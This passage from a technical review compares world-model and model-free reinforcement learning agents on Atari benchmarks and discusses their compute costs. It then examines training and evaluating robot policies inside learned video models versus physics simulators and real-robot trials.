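- Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, give 1.150 and 0.521, using a re-implementation in PyTorch.
- *NASDAQ* takes its figures of 1.25 and 0.54 from DreamerV3's own paper.

IRIS, at 0.501, beats DreamerV3 in the first two cases and loses to it in the last two.

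Simulus, the strongest token-based agent of 2025, has an IQM of 0.990 in Kim and colleagues' table. When Peng and colleagues reran it from the official implementation with the suggested settings, they got 0.913. Its average score in the game Up N Down was 10,417 in one table and 3,610 in the other. An IQM gap of less than about 0.08 between two agents from different laboratories is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

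### The leaders at the end of 2026

Some of the strongest rivals to imagination training use no learned simulator. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a model-free agent from 2023 that learns the value of each action directly from real play. It uses a much larger network than earlier agents of its kind, trains on each real step many times, and periodically resets part of the network to avoid overfitting.

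Two groups built on such methods in 2026. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes an agent that averages several value networks and resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. Feigenbaum and colleagues created MeanQ-BBF by training five copies of BBF that share their value estimates.

The two leading agents trained in imagination both extend Simulus. In EASimulus, by Peng and colleagues, the world model also predicts which parts of the picture are about to change. Kim and colleagues added their step that copies tokens from the previous frame.

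| Agent | Year | Where the policy learns | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulus with copying step | 2026 | imagination | 1.616 | 1.092 |
| Stabilised Q-learning agent | 2026 | real experience | 1.799 | 1.070 |
| BBF | 2023 | real experience | 2.247 | 1.045 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | imagination | 1.818 | 1.004 |
| Simulus | 2025 | imagination | 1.645 | 0.990 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | real experience | – | 0.96 |
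| DIAMOND | 2024 | imagination | 1.459 | 0.641 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | real experience, with search | 1.943 | – |

Sorting by mean would put BBF and EfficientZero first, and the leader on IQM would rank ahead of only DIAMOND. IRIS, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND now reach 45% to 60% of the best IQM. These comparisons don't include Dreamer 4 or Genie.

The two extensions of Simulus show that one or two games can distort the mean in either direction. With the copying step, the score in Breakout fell from 148.9 to 75.4. That drop alone lowers the mean by 0.10, so the agent's mean fell even though its IQM rose. EASimulus raised the mean by 0.21 over Peng and colleagues' rerun of Simulus, but about four fifths of that gain came from Breakout and Krull. Its IQM rose by 0.09. Against the higher published figure for Simulus, the gain is only 0.014.

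The top five entries are too close to rank. Agents trained in imagination appear to have caught up with the best model-free agents on this benchmark, but nobody has shown that they are ahead. They took until 2025 or 2026 to match BBF's 2023 result.

The MeanQ-BBF result in the table used two training updates per real step because Feigenbaum and colleagues lacked the compute for BBF's usual eight. BBF itself scored only 0.84 under those conditions, so the ensemble did improve on it.

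### Would the techniques combine?

Alonso and colleagues put BBF and EfficientZero, which both scored higher than DIAMOND, in an appendix. They explain that the techniques behind these agents are "orthogonal and not directly comparable" to DIAMOND's. BBF relies on resets and on changing its settings during training, and EfficientZero relies on a computationally intensive search before each move. They argue that either agent's techniques could be added to DIAMOND and suggest this as future work.

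Comparing DIAMOND mainly with other agents that learn in imagination is a better way to judge the quality of its simulator. But for anyone who only wants the best score from two hours of play, all the agents are directly comparable, including those that don't learn in imagination, because they took the same number of real actions. In that comparison, DIAMOND was not the most efficient.

Only experiments can show whether the techniques would add up. Simulus is encouraging because its high score came from combining several such additions. But to make their ensemble work with BBF, Feigenbaum and colleagues switched off two of BBF's own components, because averaging several networks already did the same job. When they instead made BBF's network about five times larger without further changes, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72.

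Search would be particularly slow for DIAMOND because each simulated step takes three passes through the diffusion model. A search over 50 simulated steps would take 150 passes before every move. EfficientZero avoids this by searching in a compact latent space. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, also trains its value network on the average value over the search's simulated trajectories, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

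Resets look easier to add, but their benefit is hard to predict. They help networks that train many times on the same small set of real data. DIAMOND's policy trains on newly generated frames, so it may need resets less than BBF does. Its diffusion model trains repeatedly on the same real frames and might benefit more.

### What two hours of play cost to process

DIAMOND needs about 2.9 days (70 hours) on one consumer graphics card to learn from 1.85 hours of Atari play, or about 38 hours of computing for every hour of real experience. Running all 26 games five times took 1.03 years of graphics-card time. Comparing four versions of the agent properly would take four times as much.

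Zhang and colleagues trained STORM in 4.3 hours per game on an older consumer graphics card. DIAMOND therefore used at least 16 times as much computing for almost the same IQM, or for a lead of 0.08 if we exclude STORM's Freeway demonstration. The extra computing gives DIAMOND a simulator that generates full images, which STORM's policy doesn't need.

Model-free agents can also need a lot of computing. MeanQ-BBF used about eight times as much as BBF, partly because computing a training target for each of its five networks requires evaluating all five, which makes 25 evaluations instead of one. It raised IQM by 0.12. The single enlarged network used 14 times as much computing as BBF and did worse.

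### When the trade pays

Training in a simulator is worth its cost if

real steps saved × cost of a real step > extra computing cost

Suppose a graphics card costs $0.50 an hour and a robot with someone to supervise it costs $50 an hour. DIAMOND's 70 hours of computing would then cost $35, which would be justified if it saved more than 42 minutes of robot time.

By contrast, if an Atari emulator runs 1,000 actions a second, it can supply 250 million actions in the 70 hours that DIAMOND needs to learn from 100,000. The 50 million actions of ordinary Atari training would take only 14 hours. A learned simulator is therefore a poor choice for someone who only wants a good Breakout player. The benchmark limits real actions to represent environments where they are hard to collect.

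When a bad action can break a robot or injure someone, the number of bad actions matters more than the hours of interaction. The online loop reduces that number, but only offline training avoids the risk during learning.

The number of real steps saved must also be measured against the best alternative. On Atari, BBF reaches an IQM similar to that of the best imagination-trained agents with the same 100,000 actions, so the saving over BBF is roughly zero.

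The advantage of imagination training may be larger on other benchmarks. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, Kim and colleagues' agent scored 99.5 in Breakout after one million steps, while a model-free agent called Artificial Dopamine scored 27.8 after five million. This large difference is only modest evidence for imagination training in general, because the comparison did not include BBF or a similarly strong model-free agent.

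### How much depends on the size of the model

Published world models differ in size as well as design, which makes it hard to say why one beats another. Kim compared settings across the field and found that depth, width and context length vary drastically from paper to paper. Kim's May 2026 study therefore kept the design plain and varied only the size.

An autoencoder turns each frame into 512 numbers, and a standard transformer predicts the next frame's numbers and the reward from the past. The world models learned from Kim's expert recordings, which include random actions so that the recordings also show mistakes and recoveries. The chance of a random action was 60% after 100 steps, 20% after 10,000 and close to zero at the end. It averaged about 9% overall.

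Kim first trained a separate world model for each game at seven sizes, from 2 to 96 layers (6 million to 300 million parameters), and measured the prediction error on recordings that the model had not trained on. The effect of size depended on the game:

| As the model grows, prediction... | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| gets worse beyond a moderate size | 6 | Alien, Breakout, Ms Pacman |
| gets worse, then better again | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
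| keeps improving | 12 | Assault, Boxing, Krull |
| stops changing at a small size | 6 | Freeway, Frostbite, Seaquest |

In the first group, large models fitted their training data almost perfectly but predicted new data worse, which is ordinary overfitting. Pong went through both phases, with error falling up to 8 layers, rising between 12 and 48, and reaching its lowest point at 96. An architecture can therefore look better than a rival simply because its size happens to suit Breakout.

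Kim then trained a single model, at sizes of up to 1.2 billion parameters, on all 26 games. Once the model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger did not make it worse in any game. Kim's explanation is that the variety of games prevents overfitting to any one of them. A single-game model of the same depth and width was still more accurate in the four games Kim compared. The shared model also learned from 2.6 million real steps in total, so it is not an example of learning from two hours of play.

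Policies trained inside the best single-game models reached a median of 0.770 of the expert's score (mean 0.749). Errors in predicted rewards may explain part of the shortfall, since policies tended to do better in games where the separate reward predictor was more accurate (rank correlation 0.41).

Kim also checked whether lower prediction error led to better policies. In three of four games, the size with the lower error gave a significantly better policy. In the fourth, Kung Fu Master, size made little difference. This is more encouraging than Kieto's experience, where no measure inside the model revealed the policy's collapse. The data probably explains the difference, because Kim's recordings covered expert play, whereas Kieto's policy moved into situations the model had rarely seen.

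The study is good evidence that size can decide a comparison between world models. Its case for a generalist simulator is weaker, because the policies were trained in single-game models and not in the shared one.

### A checklist

1. Count the real steps, in the same unit. Some papers count frames and others count actions. In Peng and colleagues' robot-control tests, for example, one million environment steps are 500,000 decisions, because each action lasts two steps. Games played to choose the best version of a policy also use real experience, even if the headline figure leaves them out.

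2. Add the data that came from somewhere else. STORM's Freeway demonstration is a small case. Kim's recordings are a large one, because the experts behind them needed up to 1,000 times as many real steps as the recordings contain. For Dreamer 4, the same question applies to the comparison with VPT's data.

3. Ask how many tuning runs came first. Kim and colleagues helpfully list the values they tried for six settings on Craftax-classic and chose the ones with the highest return. Even if they changed one setting at a time and ran each version once, that makes 13 runs of a million steps behind a result that counts as one million. This matters less if the same settings then work on a new task without further tuning.

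4. Put the computing next to the score. Graphics-card hours per run are the most useful figure, together with the type of card and the number of runs. A method that is twice as good but 16 times as slow may still be the right choice for a robot.

5. Look for the number of seeds and the interval. With five runs per game, a small lead without an interval is not evidence of anything. The stabilised Q-learning agent's lead of 0.025 over BBF is an example.

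6. Recompute the aggregate if the paper gives scores for each game. Removing the three highest games takes a minute. If the ranking changes, the claim is about those games.

7. Check that the baseline had the same data and the same care. Rainbow caught up with SimPLe once other researchers had retuned it. Kim and colleagues ran this check on themselves by giving the agent they built on their own improved settings. After 500,000 steps on Craftax-classic, the settings alone raised its return from 48.2% to 54.3%, while the complete new agent reached 63.1%. About 40% of the apparent gain therefore came from tuning.

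## Training robot policies inside video models

Unlike an Atari emulator, a robot has to carry out every attempt in real time. Someone has to reset the scene between attempts, for example by putting a cup back on the table, and stop the arm before it breaks something. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) lists these difficulties as the reason for moving reinforcement learning from physical robots to learned simulators.

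DayDreamer ran Dreamer's method on real robots in 2022, but *VLAW* notes that such early systems often learned a model of only one task. Dreamer 4's robot results are generated videos, not trained policies. Most work since 2025 adapts a large pretrained video model to a robot's actions. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "push the cube into the dustpan" into movements. The policy has already learned to imitate human demonstrations, and practice in the video model is supposed to improve it.

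### How a robot differs from a game

An Atari agent picks one action from a short list, while a robot arm needs about seven numbers per step, six for the position and angle of the hand and one for the gripper. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) output actions in chunks, often of 24 steps or more, so the video model has to generate a whole chunk of frames before the policy gets a new image.

Contact is harder to simulate than anything in Pong. Wang and colleagues point out that a predicted hand can reach the right object with the wrong friction or force, neither of which is visible in the pixels. Many robots also have several cameras, including one on the wrist, and the generated views have to be consistent with each other. No program scores the attempts, so a person or a second model has to decide whether each one succeeded.

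### Four uses of a video model

Developers use robot video models in four ways, and only one of them is reinforcement learning.

- To make extra training video. DreamGen generates videos of a robot doing tasks, works out which actions would produce them, and adds the result to the data that a policy imitates.
- To evaluate a finished policy. The policy acts in the model and the developers count its successes, but the policy does not change.
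- To plan. In a system called GPC, the policy proposes several action sequences, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the best one.
- To train by reinforcement learning, as Dreamer, IRIS and DIAMOND do.

*VLAW* falls between the first and the last. Its policy acts in the model and a judge labels the attempts, but the policy then learns only by copying the successes. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared copying with reinforcement learning on four real tasks. The starting policy succeeded in 29% of attempts on average. Copying its successful imagined attempts left the rate at 29%, while reinforcement learning in the same video model raised it to 68%. Copying worked better in *VLAW*, where it added 11.6 points, but *VLAW* had first retrained its model on the policy's real failures.

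### World-VLA-Loop

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a common fault of video models, which often show failed actions as successes. If the gripper closes slightly to one side of a cup, the real attempt fails, but models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2 often generate a video in which the robot picks the cup up, so a policy trained in such a model would be rewarded for missing the cup.

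The fault comes from the data, which mostly shows successes because people record robots mainly for imitation. Liu and colleagues therefore collected near misses. They first adapted Cosmos-Predict 2 with 35,000 clips from ManiSkill, a physics simulator where they could cause failures by shifting the arm's target slightly. For each real task, they then added 80 to 100 recordings of successes and near misses.

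Their model predicts the reward as well as the frames. A small network takes the video model's internal representation and outputs whether the task has succeeded, and the two train together on

video loss + λ · Σₜ (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

where rₜ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. DIAMOND keeps its reward network separate. Here the joint training also improved the video, presumably because the generator had to represent the difference between a grasp and a near miss. In a test on recorded real-robot actions, the generated outcome matched the real one in 90% of clips. Without the reward network the figure was 80%, and without the near misses it was 54%, close to a coin toss.

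The learning rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no value network. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting image, and each attempt's advantage is

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The successes get an advantage of 1.62 and the failures −0.54, and every action gets the advantage of its attempt. If all eight fail, the group contains no information. That happens about 32% of the time for a policy with a 13% success rate and 85% of the time for one with a 2% success rate, so the method works only for a policy that already succeeds sometimes.

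Without a value network, each imagined attempt also has to run until the task ends, which takes about 220 frames in most of the simulated tasks. The squared pixel error more than doubles between rollouts of 200 and 300 frames, and Liu and colleagues left out tasks that need more than 300.

They tested the policy on a real arm with 30 attempts per task, before training in the model and after each of two rounds:

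| Task | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Between rounds, the researchers ran the improved policy on the real robot, added its successes and near misses to the data, and retrained the video model. The round 2 policy started again from the original imitation policy, so its higher score comes from the better simulator rather than longer training.

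Across both tasks, successes in 60 attempts rose from 12 to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The total gain is far too large to be luck, but the increase from 23 to 31 could be, so the evidence that the second round helped is only moderate. The real-robot tests also compare the results only with the starting policy, so it is unclear whether using the same robot time in another way would have helped more.

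The experiments in LIBERO, another physics simulator, allow a better comparison because the policy can also be trained directly in the environment that the video model imitates. Liu and colleagues treated LIBERO as the real world, trained a video model of it, and trained the policy in that model. The policy's average success rate on six tasks rose from 82.9% to 95.7%, close to the roughly 98.6% reached by training directly in LIBERO.

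### Why the simulator has to follow the policy

Like Kieto's game model, Liu and colleagues' video model made mistakes once the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour. After round 1, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the model simulated that movement wrongly and rewarded it. Training the model on recordings of this mistake fixed the problem.

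*VLAW* measured the effect on 50 real clips of a robot handling objects. A model trained on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips where the robot failed. After also training on the policy's own attempts, it made this mistake in one clip. It also became slightly too likely to predict failure, missing four of the 30 successes instead of two.

This repair takes robot time in every round. *VLAW* used 50 attempts for each of five groups of tasks in each of two rounds, or 500 in all, plus 125 demonstrations. If an attempt and its reset take two minutes, the 500 attempts take about 17 hours. Most of the improvement came directly from those attempts. The full method raised the success rate by 39.2 points, and a policy that only copied its real successes scored 11.6 points lower than the full method.

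A fixed simulator can be good enough if the policy cannot move far from the data. *WEVO* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept its video model frozen through 15 rounds of training, and success on the real robot still rose. The method also freezes the imitation policy and learns only a small correction to its actions. The video model was trained on 11 hours of simulated "play" that included slips, collisions and failed grasps. The policy did need fresh imagined experience. It reached 58.3% success when it learned from 480 rollouts generated by the original policy, compared with 75.0% when each new version of the policy generated its own.

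### Does success in the model predict success on the robot?

Studies of this usually take several finished policies, measure each one's success rate in the model and on the robot, and compute the Pearson correlation r. If the points lie on a rising straight line, r is 1, even if the model's success rates are wrong. For example, if three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on the robot and 50%, 70% and 90% in the model, r is 1 although the model overestimates each success rate by 30 percentage points.

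The published correlations are high. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports r = 0.989 for eight policies against RoboArena, a large benchmark of real-robot tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 90 matched sessions. However, its model only replays the actions each policy chose, so the policy never reacts to a generated image.

The remaining errors mostly make policies look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they really are, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly inflated scores. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a physics simulator as the reference and found that the baseline model inflated scores most for weak policies. Its predictions followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate. The model completes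 some failed grasps, so a policy that never succeeds would score about 9%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about right.

This bias is tolerable in evaluation, since the better policy usually still scores higher. It is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy can exploit the invented grasps. The policies in these studies were also trained outside the video models. Wang and colleagues warn that a model cannot be used to certify a policy trained inside it, because the policy has been optimised against the same errors that the test would have to catch. The one encouraging sign is that success in Chen and colleagues' model and success on their robot rose together during training.

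Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the simulator and then test the resulting policies on a robot. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) trained one policy in an ordinary video model and another in a version corrected with simulated examples of what different actions lead to. Each policy made 50 attempts in each of four scenes, and the operator did not know which was running. The policy trained in the corrected model succeeded in 76.5% of attempts, compared with 46.0% for the other. The largest gain, from 14% to 62%, was on a two-step task. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), policies trained with a model that followed actions more closely had success rates 12 to 24 points higher on four real tasks, although with 25 attempts per test a 12-point lead is only three successes. *GroundedDream* corrected its model with 80 real recordings and gained 12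 points over the uncorrected one. These results are strong evidence that a policy's success depends on how faithfully the simulator responds to actions.

### The case for physics simulators

A conventional simulator calculates motion and contact from equations, so an object does not vanish when the camera turns away and a missed grasp does not turn into a successful one. It also resets instantly and can check success from objects' exact positions. The traditional objection is that someone has to build every scene by hand. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this work to less than 20 minutes per scene by reconstructing the room from a short video scan.

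The simulator ranked policies well, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with real results across six environments, with a low of 0.81. In the same test, Ctrl-World, an open video model, often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something, and it ranked some policies in the wrong order.

Developers of video models reply that their models have improved and that physics simulators struggle with cloth, food and other soft objects. *RoboWorld*'s result seven months later suggests that the models have improved, though the two studies tested different sets of policies. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists the handling of soft objects among the main advantages of video, and Jain and colleagues concede that point. By combining real motion with simulated images, they also found that the mismatch in appearance was their main source of error, and appearance is what video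 models are best at.

Sharma and colleagues trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a physics simulator built to resemble their robot's surroundings, and in a video model. They then ran 50 real attempts per task:

| Task | Imitation only | Physics simulator | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
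| Eggplant into the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the video model did better on three of the four tasks, even though the video model's training tasks did not include these four and the simulator's did. Some of the gap may come from the different rewards. The policy in the simulator got partial credit at each step, while the one in the video model got a single verdict from GPT-4o at the end.

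The other direct comparison is harsher on the physics simulator. Chen and colleagues worked with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that has to walk, turn, squat and lift. Its policy first learned from 200 simulated demonstrations per task. They then improved it in three ways and made 20 real attempts per task with each version:

| Training after imitation | Bottle into box | Bottle into floor basket | Lift and carry basket | Mean |
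|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the physics simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded real attempts | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the video model | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

Training in the physics simulator made the policy worse. Chen and colleagues think the policy exploited small differences between the simulated and real images. Success in the simulator was also a poor measure of performance on the real robot. As the policy trained in the video model improved on the real robot, its success in the simulator stayed level on two tasks and fell on the third.

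Both comparisons come from groups that were building a video-model system, so the simulator was the baseline and probably got less tuning. WEVO also depends heavily on physics simulation. The simulator supplied its first policy and its play data, and even during the imagined rollouts a physics engine computes how the robot's body moves while the video model generates what the camera would show. The result is therefore good evidence for combining video models with physics simulation, but only weak evidence that they can replace it.

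### The case for real trials

In the humanoid experiment, reinforcement learning on real data was limited to 20 recorded attempts per task, whereas the video model generated 480 new ones. The comparison shows that training in a video model makes better use of the same recordings, but not that it would outperform practice on the robot itself.

The 20 recordings per task also took more robot time than their number suggests. Chen and colleagues wanted ten successes and ten failures for each task and discarded the surplus failures. At the starting policy's success rates, ten successes would take about 25, 50 and 100 attempts on the three tasks, or roughly 175 in total, compared with the 60 recordings they kept.

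Real practice can be surprisingly quick on a small table-top arm. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, compared several methods on five tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations:

| Method | Where the policy practises | Mean success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | on the robot, with a person correcting it | 56% | 83 minutes |
| WMPO | in the video model | 69% | 547 minutes |
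| WorldSample | on the robot, plus generated variations | 82% | 64 minutes |

WorldSample takes a real attempt, changes its actions slightly and has the video model generate what would have happened. Each real attempt yields several generated ones that stay close to what the robot actually did. Generated data can still make the value network too optimistic, so Xue and colleagues balance generated successes against generated failures and give generated data less weight while the policy is uncertain. WorldSample did best on all five tasks, but its success rate on assembly, the hardest, was only 42%, compared with 23% for WMPO and 10% for HIL-SERL.

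Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning takes 12 hours on eight H100 graphics cards for each task, not counting the training of the video model. At $3 per card-hour that is $288, or nearly six hours of robot time at the $50 an hour assumed earlier for a robot and its supervisor. A table-top arm can learn some simple tasks in less time than that, so training it directly can be cheaper. The video model is much easier to justify for a humanoid, which may fall over and so cannot safely practise the same way.
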